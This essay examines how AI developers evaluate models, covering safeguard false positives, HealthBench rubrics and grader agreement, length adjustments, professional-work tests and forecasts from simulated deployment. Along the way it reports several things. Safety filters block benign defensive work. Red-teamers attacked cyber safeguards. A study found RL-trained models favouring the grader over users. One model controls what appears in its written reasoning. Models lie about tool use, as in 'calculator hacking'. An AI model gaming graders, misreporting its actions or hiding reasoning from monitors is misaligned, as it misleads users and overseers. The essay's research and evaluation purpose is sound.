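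A fallback rate also depends on whether the developer counts sessions or requests. Suppose each session contains 20 requests and each request has the same independent chance of a fallback. If 5% of sessions include at least one fallback, the chance per request is about 0.26%, or one in 390. A developer could choose whichever figure made its product look better, so it should publish both.

Long tasks are much more likely to trigger a fallback. At the same rate per request, a 200-request session would have a 40% chance of at least one. Someone who ran one 20-request session a day would have a 79% chance of at least one fallback within 30 days. Real fallbacks cluster by subject, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show how a company could truthfully report that 95% of sessions were unaffected while many regular users complained.

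An overall interruption rate can hide a subject in which the product hardly works. If 1% of sessions concerned biology and the filter interrupted all of them, the overall rate would rise by only one percentage point. A biologist would find the model useless for her work even though the company's average looked good. The September and November reports gave separate figures for some subjects, which helps, but a biologist still cannot work out from a percentage reduction how often she will be interrupted.

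A filter can also produce false positives on tasks unrelated to the subject it is meant to cover. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points, although the tasks did not involve cybersecurity.

The overall fallback rate also limits how precise the filter can be. If 4% of sessions included a fallback and one session in 1,000 was harmful, at most one in 40 sessions with a fallback could be harmful. Anthropic does not publish an estimate of how many sessions are harmful, and one would be difficult to make because it would miss people who successfully disguise their purpose.

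### Measuring false positives on real traffic

Developers can avoid some of the problems of invented prompts by using real requests. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two earlier models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A language model grader picked out purely defensive sessions, such as patching a known vulnerability or responding to an attack. Anthropic then measured how much of this work each model's safeguards would block. Every block counts as a false positive because every session should be benign.

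Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this defensive work than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic also sampled sessions in which people searched for vulnerabilities, some in compiled programs and some in source code. Under its policy, the classifiers should block the first group and allow the second, so the test can reveal both harmful work they miss and permitted work they block. Sonnet 5's safeguards missed some of the searches in compiled programs. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer source code searches than Fable 5 and slightly fewer than Opus 5 had at launch, though the gap with Opus 5 was probably within the noise.

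The results depend heavily on the grader. If 2% of the sessions it labels as defensive are actually harmful, a classifier that made no mistakes would block all of them and still have a measured false-positive rate of about 2%. The measured rate can also be too low. If the grader and the classifier both wrongly treat some kind of harmless request as harmful, the grader will leave those requests out of the benign set, and the classifier's mistakes on them won't be counted.

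Sampling only cybersecurity traffic also leaves out false alarms on unrelated work. Traffic from earlier models may not represent what people ask of Fable 5.1 either, since users tend to give harder and longer tasks to a more capable model. The policy's definition of a false positive also excludes blocks that Anthropic intended, such as those that deny a professional penetration tester help with legitimate work.

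This method requires developers to keep real conversations for a time, which many businesses dislike. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all traffic to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find and reduce false positives. It promised not to train new Claude models on the data. According to Digital Pakistan, with Fable 5.1 it introduced a system for enterprise customers that stores the data on cloud infrastructure the customers control. This gives customers more privacy, but a developer that sees less traffic may find it harder to learn when its filter is wrong.

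To test whether Fable 5.1's classifiers miss harmful requests, Anthropic ran them on examples from every category of harmful cybersecurity use, and they got the highest possible score. That test can no longer show improvement, and it contains examples Anthropic already knew about, while attackers look for new ones. So Anthropic also hired outside testers. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking the safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

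Gray Swan, another security company, tried 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones with an automated attacker. The attacker obtained useful information on two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. That is a good result, but if the 100 harmful queries were a random sample of what attackers might ask, the true success rate for harmful queries could still be as high as about 3%.

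## How are expert standards of useful work turned into metrics?

An answer that passes the filters is of little use if it is wrong or leaves out something important. Ordinary users often can't tell, and the experts who can don't have time to read every response from every candidate model. Developers therefore have experts write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for what a good response should contain. Another AI model, the grader, then checks responses against the rubric.

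### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's main rubric test for health is HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build it. They wrote 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which describes a similar test for AI agents that review medical research.

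Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, explains the scoring. Each criterion has positive points if a response should meet it and negative points if it should not. The grader reads the conversation and the response and decides, one criterion at a time, whether the response meets it. The score is

score = points earned / total positive points available

Suppose physicians wrote the following rubric for the patient who took two paracetamol tablets an hour ago and wants two more. The criteria and points are invented.

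| Criterion | Points | Short, correct answer | Long answer with a lecture | "Ask a doctor" | "Take two more now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to wait until four hours after the last dose | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Says to check other medicines for paracetamol | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the daily limit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Says where to get further help | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Says she can take more now | −9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
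| Lectures her about relying on painkillers | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score (out of 22 points) | | 86% | 91% | 14% | −41% |

The rubric separates good advice from bad very well. It also ranks the long answer above the short one, because the line about further help adds three points and the lecture subtracts only two. A four-point penalty for the lecture would reverse the order.

*GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing medical test, criticizes HealthBench because its physicians set the weights by hand, without a transparent rationale or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. GAPS instead generates its rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines. That would help with the four-hour interval, which comes straight from official guidance, but no guideline specifies how many points to deduct for a needless lecture.

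About 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy, while only 8% concern how clear the response is. A model can therefore raise its score more by adding content than by writing more clearly.

This may partly explain why physicians who wrote their own answers without AI scored only 13%, while those who could work from the answers of OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 48%, about the same as the models alone (49%). A doctor typing a reply by hand will rarely cover ten separate points, so a score of 13% does not mean that the replies were dangerous.

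But the rubrics don't fully explain the models' lead. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, above the physicians' answers, and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed. However, the judges were physicians, and patients might value other things, such as a short reply.

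### Checking the grader against physicians

HealthBench's original grader was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. To check whether it graded as physicians would, OpenAI compared its decisions with those of physicians who had read the same responses. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physician data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. In each case, two to five physicians decided whether a response met one of 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations.

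Simple agreement would be a poor measure here because physicians marked the criteria as met 77% of the time. A useless grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI therefore used the macro F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The useless grader would get 0.87 for "met" but 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 would be about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. A study of Google's AI search summaries, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), repeated the check on 3,000 sampled cases and got 0.707.

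Physicians agree with one another about as well as GPT-4.1 agrees with them. *MeditronFO* (2026), a report on open medical models, gives physicians an agreement score of 0.672 when each is compared with the others who judged the same case. GPT-4.1 can therefore stand in for a physician on these criteria, but a single physician is not a very reliable judge, since physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases.

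Borgohain and Mariathas studied why the physicians disagreed. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The rest depended on the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. Test writers could therefore reduce disagreement by giving fuller information, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

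Small disagreements about criteria can add up to large differences in scores. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians graded the same responses with the same rubrics. Their agreement on individual criteria was 0.756, slightly higher than in OpenAI's data, but their total scores for a response differed by 23.5 percentage points on average.

Random errors of this kind mostly cancel out over thousands of conversations, but a grader's consistent strictness does not. In the Japanese test, GPT-6.1 Sol's agreement with the physicians' settled verdicts was 0.795, but its total scores were on average 22 points lower than theirs.

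A grader can also be too lenient. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on OpenAI's physician check, nearly as high as GPT-4.1. But when *MeditronFO* used it to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 points higher on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. The physician check covers only the 34 consensus criteria. Most of the test consists of criteria written for individual conversations, and Gemma graded those more leniently than GPT-4.1 did.

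Scores from different graders are not comparable. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a HealthBench score of 67.1% before any adjustment for length, with its own Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader. OpenAI reports 56.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The gap may arise because Opus 5 gives better answers, because Opus 4.8 scores the same answers higher than OpenAI's grader does, or both.

### Working out the length adjustment

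The long paracetamol answer won because it had more chances to meet a criterion. Length also helps in public voting, but there it works through voters' tastes, while on HealthBench it works through arithmetic. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra system card that longer answers can raise scores without making a model more useful or safer. It therefore reports a length-adjusted score. For HealthBench,

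adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (*L* − 2,000) / 500

where *L* is the length of the answer in characters. An answer of 2,000 characters, roughly 300 to 350 English words, keeps its score. Each additional 500 characters cost 2.99 points, and each 500 fewer add the same amount.

| | Raw score | Mean length | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | −1.9 | 56.5 |
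| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | +1.4 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | +1.4 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.8 points before the adjustment and trails it by 0.5 points afterward. The reversal depends on the rate OpenAI chose. The two models would tie at about 2.55 points per 500 characters, and GPT-5.5 would stay ahead at any lower rate.

A half-point lead is also too small to mean much. When Inspect Evals ran several models on 250 HealthBench conversations, each score had a standard error of about 1.9 points. With all 5,000 conversations, the standard error would be about 0.4 for each score and about 0.6 for the difference between two models. The error for the difference is probably somewhat lower, because both models answer the same questions, but it is safest to treat GPT-5.5 and Sol as equal after adjustment.

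The formula deducts the same number of points for every 500 extra characters, regardless of how much they burden the reader. In the paracetamol answer, a warning about cold remedies and a lecture about painkillers would lose equally many points if they were equally long. The answer can regain points for the warning, but only if a physician included it in the rubric. The rate is also the same for simple and complicated questions and for every language, though Japanese usually takes far fewer characters than English to say the same thing.

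A blank answer would earn no points under the rubric, but the formula's bonus for brevity would raise its score to about 12, nearly as high as the physicians scored without AI. The adjustment is most reliable when comparing models whose answers are similar in length and not far from 2,000 characters.

The table gives OpenAI's revised HealthBench results for Astra. OpenAI published the system card on 3 September 2026 and revised the results on 22 September because it had run the tests with a wrong configuration. Anthropic also found that its software for GDP.pdf, a test of work with long professional documents, had been cutting off some documents after 100 pages. Scores rose significantly once it fixed the fault. Correcting how a test is run can therefore change a model's score by more than the gap between two models.

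### Why OpenAI now prefers HealthBench Professional

OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling for the best models. If physicians disagree about whether responses meet the criteria, no model can reach 100%, and the remaining differences near the practical limit are mostly noise. The HealthBench Consensus subset contains only the 34 criteria on which physicians had agreed. All five OpenAI models in the Astra system card had adjusted scores between 95.1 and 95.6 on this subset.

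The company now recommends HealthBench Professional, a 2026 test of 525 conversations that physicians wrote to represent how clinicians use a chatbot. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists its three areas as advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, and other physicians reviewed the material in several stages.

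The newer test, HealthBench Professional, separates models much better than HealthBench does. The same five models span 2.5 points on HealthBench after adjustment and 12.9 points on HealthBench Professional, from 51.8 for GPT-5.5 to 64.7 for Astra. OpenAI also found that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on its private tests much better than gains on HealthBench did. This is good evidence that the larger spread reflects real differences, though outsiders cannot check it.

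With only 525 cases, chance affects the result more. If scores vary from case to case as much as they did in the Inspect Evals runs, the difference between two models has a standard error of nearly two points. Astra's 4.2-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is a little more than twice that.

A developer that relies on HealthBench Professional also shifts its testing toward the needs of clinicians. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and most of them are not clinicians. A model could become better at summarizing research for a cardiologist without improving its answers to a patient with a headache. OpenAI still reports every version of HealthBench, and the older ones remain useful for judging how well a model serves patients, although they can no longer show small improvements.

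### Is the work good enough to use?

A rubric score of 65% could mean that most answers are usable but lack some detail, or that a third of them are useless. Several tests of professional work instead measure whether someone would accept the finished product.

OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, collects tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a set of slides, from 44 occupations in nine industries. Experts in the occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and human evaluators judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the coding company Cognition judged AI-written changes by a standard from software development: whether a project's maintainer, the person who decides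 which changes to accept, would merge them.

| Test | Who judges, or whose standard applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in the occupation compare the work with a professional's | Share of wins and ties |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Blind comparisons between models' work | Claude Opus 5 led with 1861 Elo points |
| AA-Briefcase | A panel of AI models, using rubrics and comparisons | Claude Opus 5 led with 1720 Elo points |
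| Legal Agent Benchmark | An AI model applies criteria written by experts | Claude Opus 5 met every criterion in 23.6% of tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators compare the work with a professional's | 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025; 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | The standard of a project's maintainer | 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 |

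Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs two successors to GDPval. GDPval-AA uses 220 of the original tasks, and in its first version an AI model judged the work instead of experts. AA-Briefcase uses projects that involve thousands of files and would take people several weeks. Both rank models in Elo points. This makes it cheap to test every new model, but it removes the comparison with a human professional. Opus 5's score of 1861 means that it usually beats other models, but the score doesn't measure whether a client could use its work.

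A model's score on the Legal Agent Benchmark depends heavily on how success is defined. The legal software company Harvey built the benchmark from more than 1,200 tasks of the kind a law firm partner gives an associate. Each task has 23 to 194 criteria, with a median of 56. Opus 5 met 93.7% of the criteria on average but met all of them in only 23.6% of tasks. On a set of tasks that Harvey keeps private, it met a slightly higher share of the criteria (94.1%) but met all of them in only 11.7% of tasks, probably because its mistakes were spread over more of the tasks.

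The average share of criteria met gives too high a score to a model whose one mistake is to miss the deadline for an appeal. But the stricter measure can be unfair, since a single disputed detail fails the whole task. It is also very sensitive to grading errors. If the grader wrongly failed one criterion in 100, independently each time, a flawless piece of work with 56 criteria would pass only 57% of the time (0.99^56 ≈ 0.57). A developer should publish both numbers, as Anthropic did for this test. For GDP.pdf, it reported only the average.

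The Remote Labor Index is easier to relate to real use. Suppose a client normally pays a freelancer $100 for a project. An AI attempt costs $5, and checking it costs $15. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer. With a success rate of 2.5%, the average cost is $20 + 0.975 × $100, or $117.50, so trying the AI first wastes money. With a success rate of 41.3%, the average cost falls to about $79.

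The break-even success rate in this example is 20%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 21% in Anthropic's comparison, would barely be worth trying. If checking the work cost $45 instead of $15, even Fable 5.2 would not be worth trying. An agent that produces plausible but faulty work can therefore be less useful than its success rate suggests, because the client has to check the work more carefully.

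### Right every time

The client in that example has to check every result because she can't tell in advance which ones will fail. An average score doesn't show how predictable a model's failures are. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly. One always fails the same 3% of questions, and the other has a 3% chance of failing any question on each try. If each model answered every question four times, the first would be right all four times on 97% of questions and the second on about 89% (0.97^4). Users can learn what the first model is bad at, but they would have to check everything the second one writes.

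*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability in 18 models. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in groups of four closely related versions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and related versions, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

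The same five models gave at least one correct answer in every group of questions, so they seem to have had the necessary ability but did not always use it. Their users would see a model solve one problem and fail a nearly identical one.

The test exaggerates how often this happens in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Errors in visual perception also made up 73% of all wrong answers, so someone who only asks about text would probably see fewer failures. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

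Mistakes, like fallbacks, become more likely as tasks get longer, and they also show up when an agent repeats the same task. On Toolathlon, a test of 108 office, shopping and research tasks, Opus 5 succeeded on 80.6% of single attempts. Over three attempts at each task, it completed 87.0% of the tasks at least once but only 73.1% all three times.

If its failures had been random, it would have completed about 52% of tasks all three times, so many of the failures recurred on the same tasks. The 73.1% is more useful to a company that wants to process invoices every week, though results for its own kind of task would be better. Someone who needs a single result and can easily recognize a good one might care more about the 87.0%.

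### What automated graders get wrong

Most of these tests need a judge, and AI judges have known biases. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that strong AI judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But the judges' choice between two answers could depend on which came first, they sometimes preferred longer answers that were no better, and some appeared to favour their own answers.

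High agreement does not rule out such biases. If a grader agrees with physicians on 95% of criteria but all of its mistakes favour one company's models, those mistakes could decide which of two nearly equal models wins.

Testers can easily correct for bias from the order of answers by showing each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the judge picks the same answer twice. A grader's favouritism towards related models is harder to remove because its higher scores may reflect real quality. *JHealthBench-L* requires a second grader whenever the first comes from the same developer as a model under test, and reports the model's rank under both. Anthropic used only Opus 4.8 to grade Opus 5 on HealthBench. A second grader from another company would have been a useful check, though its absence doesn't prove that the score is too high.

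*EvidenceAgentBench* compares three AI judges with one another and has set aside 52 answers for physicians to grade without seeing the judges' marks. It fixed the sample and the analysis in advance, so no one can later pick the comparison that makes the AI judges look best.

### Training a model to satisfy the grader

A grader's weaknesses matter more once a developer uses rubrics in training. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company NAVER did this with a medical model small enough for hospitals to run on their own computers. The team simulated consultations with patients and clinicians and had another AI model, Kimi-K3, write a rubric for each of 10,000 of these consultations. An AI judge then marked KMed-31B's answers, and its marks served as the reward in reinforcement learning. The final version also learned from models trained on exam questions and diagnoses.

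On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B scored 41.9 without extended reasoning, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (38.6), Claude Opus 5 (38.3) and Gemma-4-31B, the model it was built from (23.0). But its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, against 1,700 for Sol. OpenAI's length penalty for this test, 3.92 points per 500 characters, reduced KMed's score to 25.3, below the adjusted scores of Sol (41.2) and Opus 5 (32.0).

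The adjustment also reduces the apparent gain from training, cutting KMed's improvement over Gemma from 18.9 points to 6.8. On HealthBench Professional, where OpenAI penalizes length less, the improvement fell from 12.3 points to 8.9. KMed improved by both measures, and some of the extra text may help patients. But a developer that looked only at the raw HealthBench Hard score would think it had built the best medical model in the comparison.

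Training on rubrics can also damage abilities that the rubrics don't cover. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* cites an earlier project, ConRub-Med, that raised another model's HealthBench Hard score from 9.5 to 33.2 while its score on a difficult medical exam fell from 22.4 to 17.6. NAVER avoided most of this problem by training separate specialist models for different kinds of task and then combining what they had learned.

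KMed's longer answers don't show that the model was trying to please its judge, because reinforcement learning could lengthen answers even if the model had no notion of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) tests whether models do try to please their graders, which would be more worrying. This is normally hard to test because a response that scores well with the grader usually serves the user as well. The researchers therefore trained models to believe that the grader would reward one kind of response and that users or developers wanted another, then observed which kind the models gave.

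Researchers compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. More training apparently strengthened a general tendency to do what would be rewarded, even against the wishes of the people the model was supposed to serve.

The experiment covered one run of an older model, and safety training might reduce the tendency. The beliefs were also artificial, and real models are rarely told so clearly what a grader wants. But a model with this tendency would be hardest to judge with the tests in this section, because it would do best when it could guess what the grader was looking for. A patient asking about paracetamol gives no such hints, so she might get a worse answer.

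OpenAI now looks for signs of this behaviour in the reasoning its models write before they answer. The Astra system card distinguishes between a model that only reasons about how it will be graded and one that acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. The method can find only what a model writes down, and OpenAI reports that Astra controls what appears in its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

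## Do test results predict how a model behaves with real users?

Most of the tests described so far use prompts written for testing. A good score on them predicts good behaviour in use only if the prompts resemble what people ask and the model responds to them as it would to real requests. Prompt writers can also test only for problems they have thought of. Developers have therefore turned to material from real use: conversations that went wrong, errors that users reported, and ordinary traffic replayed with a new model.

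### Tests built from past failures

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the company introduced its production benchmarks because its models had largely mastered the older safety tests. Like Astra's benchmarks, these used cases that existing models handled poorly, so the scores do not estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

Choosing cases this way can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail in 1,000 of 100,000 real conversations, with 400 of those failures in the same conversations. A test built from the old model's failures would give the old model 0% and the new one 60%, although users would see the same number of failures with either. The test would leave out the new model's other 600 failures. Comparing two models that are newer than the test avoids most of this problem.

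Outsiders know little about the test cases. Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 document gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the benchmarks test beyond category names such as "extremism" and "mental health". Without examples, a reader can't tell whether a lower score comes from clumsy answers or dangerous ones.

### Errors that users reported

To test the factual accuracy of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI similarly took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details, and had the new model respond. OpenAI reports how often the new response contains any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one.

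Suppose an older model told the patient with a headache to leave two hours between doses of paracetamol, and she flagged the mistake. If the new model correctly tells her to wait four hours but gets the daily limit wrong, it fails the first metric and passes the second. The second metric shows whether OpenAI has fixed a known mistake, while the first shows whether the model has made a different one instead. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning.

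The sample leaves out every error that nobody noticed. A patient who believes the two-hour interval has no reason to flag it, so the test probably contains too many mistakes about things people can easily check, such as a shop's opening hours, and too few that would mislead them. The sample also leaves out questions that older models answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Some flags may also be mistaken.

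### One update, three measurements

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. It measured the result with an automated test, a review by clinicians and an analysis of real traffic, so readers can compare the three.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal responses, analysed the models' responses, rated their safety or advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones. The table shows how far undesired responses fell. The first column is calculated from the compliance rates OpenAI published for its automated tests.

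| Subject | Automated test | Clinicians' review | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 94% | 42% | about 80% |

All three measurements showed an improvement, but of different sizes. On psychosis and mania, the automated test implied that 11% of the earlier failures remained, while 35% remained in real traffic. Those two measurements compare the update with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o, so their figures are not directly comparable.

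Disagreement among the clinicians may also have made the improvement look smaller than it was. Any two of them agreed on 71% to 77% of responses. They would agree on about 75% if each misjudged 15% of responses. At that error rate, if the true share of undesired responses fell from 40% to 10%, the clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 22%, so a true reduction of 75% would look like one of 49%.

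OpenAI also did not say how common the failures were to begin with. A 65% cut could take the failure rate from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

It did estimate how many people have such conversations. Besides the figures for psychosis or mania and for emotional attachment, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. City AM's *ChatGPT*, a critical commentary, converted the 0.07% for psychosis or mania into about 560,000 people a week. For the same number of users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

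OpenAI warned that these estimates could change substantially depending on the method. Only about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that were the true rate, a detector that caught 80% of such messages and wrongly flagged 0.01% of the others would flag 0.018% of all messages, nearly twice the true figure.

eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* set OpenAI's figures beside tests in which experts played people in crisis. When one character talked about "purifying" himself and his wife with fire, the model did not challenge him at first. It suggested the emergency services only after the scenario had escalated further. A few role-plays can't show whether failures have become rarer. They can show how bad the remaining ones are, which is lost when a count treats every response that falls short of the standard as equal.

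A month later, GPT-5.1's benchmark scores and live measurements conflicted. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking's benchmark score on emotional reliance fell slightly, from 0.812 to 0.785. In a live A/B test, however, the model did better than its predecessor, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant's benchmark score also fell while its live results improved, but the improvement was too small to be sure of.

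Both kinds of result could be right, because a model can get better at ordinary conversations while getting slightly worse at the benchmark ones. The benchmark conversations are typically very long and already contain bad responses from older models, so they come close to a worst case. Scores for the same model can also change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the August version of GPT-5 Instant 0.507 for emotional reliance, but the GPT-5.1 results, published 16 days later, gave it 0.688. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve.

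### Conversations with a simulated user

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken over a long conversation. For example, ChatGPT might point someone to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

A fixed transcript is a limited test of how a model behaves with real users because another model wrote the earlier responses. OpenAI now also tests models by having a simulated user talk to them about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. If the model agrees with a delusion in its third message, the simulated user can build on that, so the test covers how the model responds after its own mistake.

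OpenAI's standard tests score only the final response, but in these conversations the grader scores every message from the model. Someone in distress may act on a harmful early message, and a better one later won't undo the harm. Scoring only the last message would also pass a model that encouraged the user to depend on it for an hour and then suggested calling a friend.

The published score is the share of messages that comply with policy, so it does not show how the failures are distributed. If ten conversations each contain 30 model responses, and one response in each is unsafe, the score is 96.7%. It is also 96.7% if nine conversations are entirely safe and the tenth contains ten unsafe responses. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three subjects.

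Warning signs can also appear across separate conversations. A user might hint at self-harm on Monday and ask about paracetamol doses in a new chat on Wednesday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that the model can consult when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses in cases spanning several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The announcement does not give the starting rates.

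The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make the model treat an ordinary question as a crisis. OpenAI checked for this problem and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without the summaries.

A simulated user may not behave like a person in crisis. In an independent evaluation in August 2026, Transluce made its simulated users more realistic by using anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people seek mental health support from ChatGPT and Claude. It ran more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of models from several developers. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as role-play or creative writing about suicide.

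One would expect that pattern if developers had trained and tested mainly on emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says most evaluations in this field had concentrated on them. The company developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed experts to cover a wider range of conversations, including ones about everyday stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) added the benchmark to the system card alongside the simulated conversations and the test of user-flagged errors.

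### Replaying ordinary conversations

None of these tests can estimate how often a fault will occur in ordinary use, because they all concentrate on difficult cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that uses a representative sample. OpenAI picks messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and removes identifying details. It gives the new model each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and has it write a reply in place of the old model's. Graders then count each type of fault in the new replies, and OpenAI uses the resulting rates to forecast how often those faults will occur after release.

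Once the model is in use, OpenAI can apply the same graders to real conversations and check whether the forecast was right. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this for 20 types of fault in GPT-5.4 Thinking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They registered forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards, once they had improved the simulation but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

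The forecasts ranged from almost exact to badly wrong. These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
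| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast of how often this happens was 21 times too low. The error on emotional reliance was smaller but arguably more serious for users. The simulated rate was slightly below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was two and a half times as high.

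Across the GPT-5 releases that OpenAI examined, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. A simpler alternative is to assume that the new model will behave like the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but they were no better overall by the measure the researchers had registered in advance.

The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. In eight of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer than a forecast of no change. Developers most need to know about these changes. But the comparison favours the simulation, because nobody knows before release which categories will change this much, and a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in all of them.

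Williams and colleagues also checked how well the production benchmarks predict real use. Over three releases, there were 13 large changes in how often a particular kind of disallowed content appeared. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the benchmarks predicted seven. Three of the benchmarks' six misses concerned extremism, where they recorded no failures for any model and so could not indicate a direction. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases, while the benchmarks were right in 16, only slightly better than chance.

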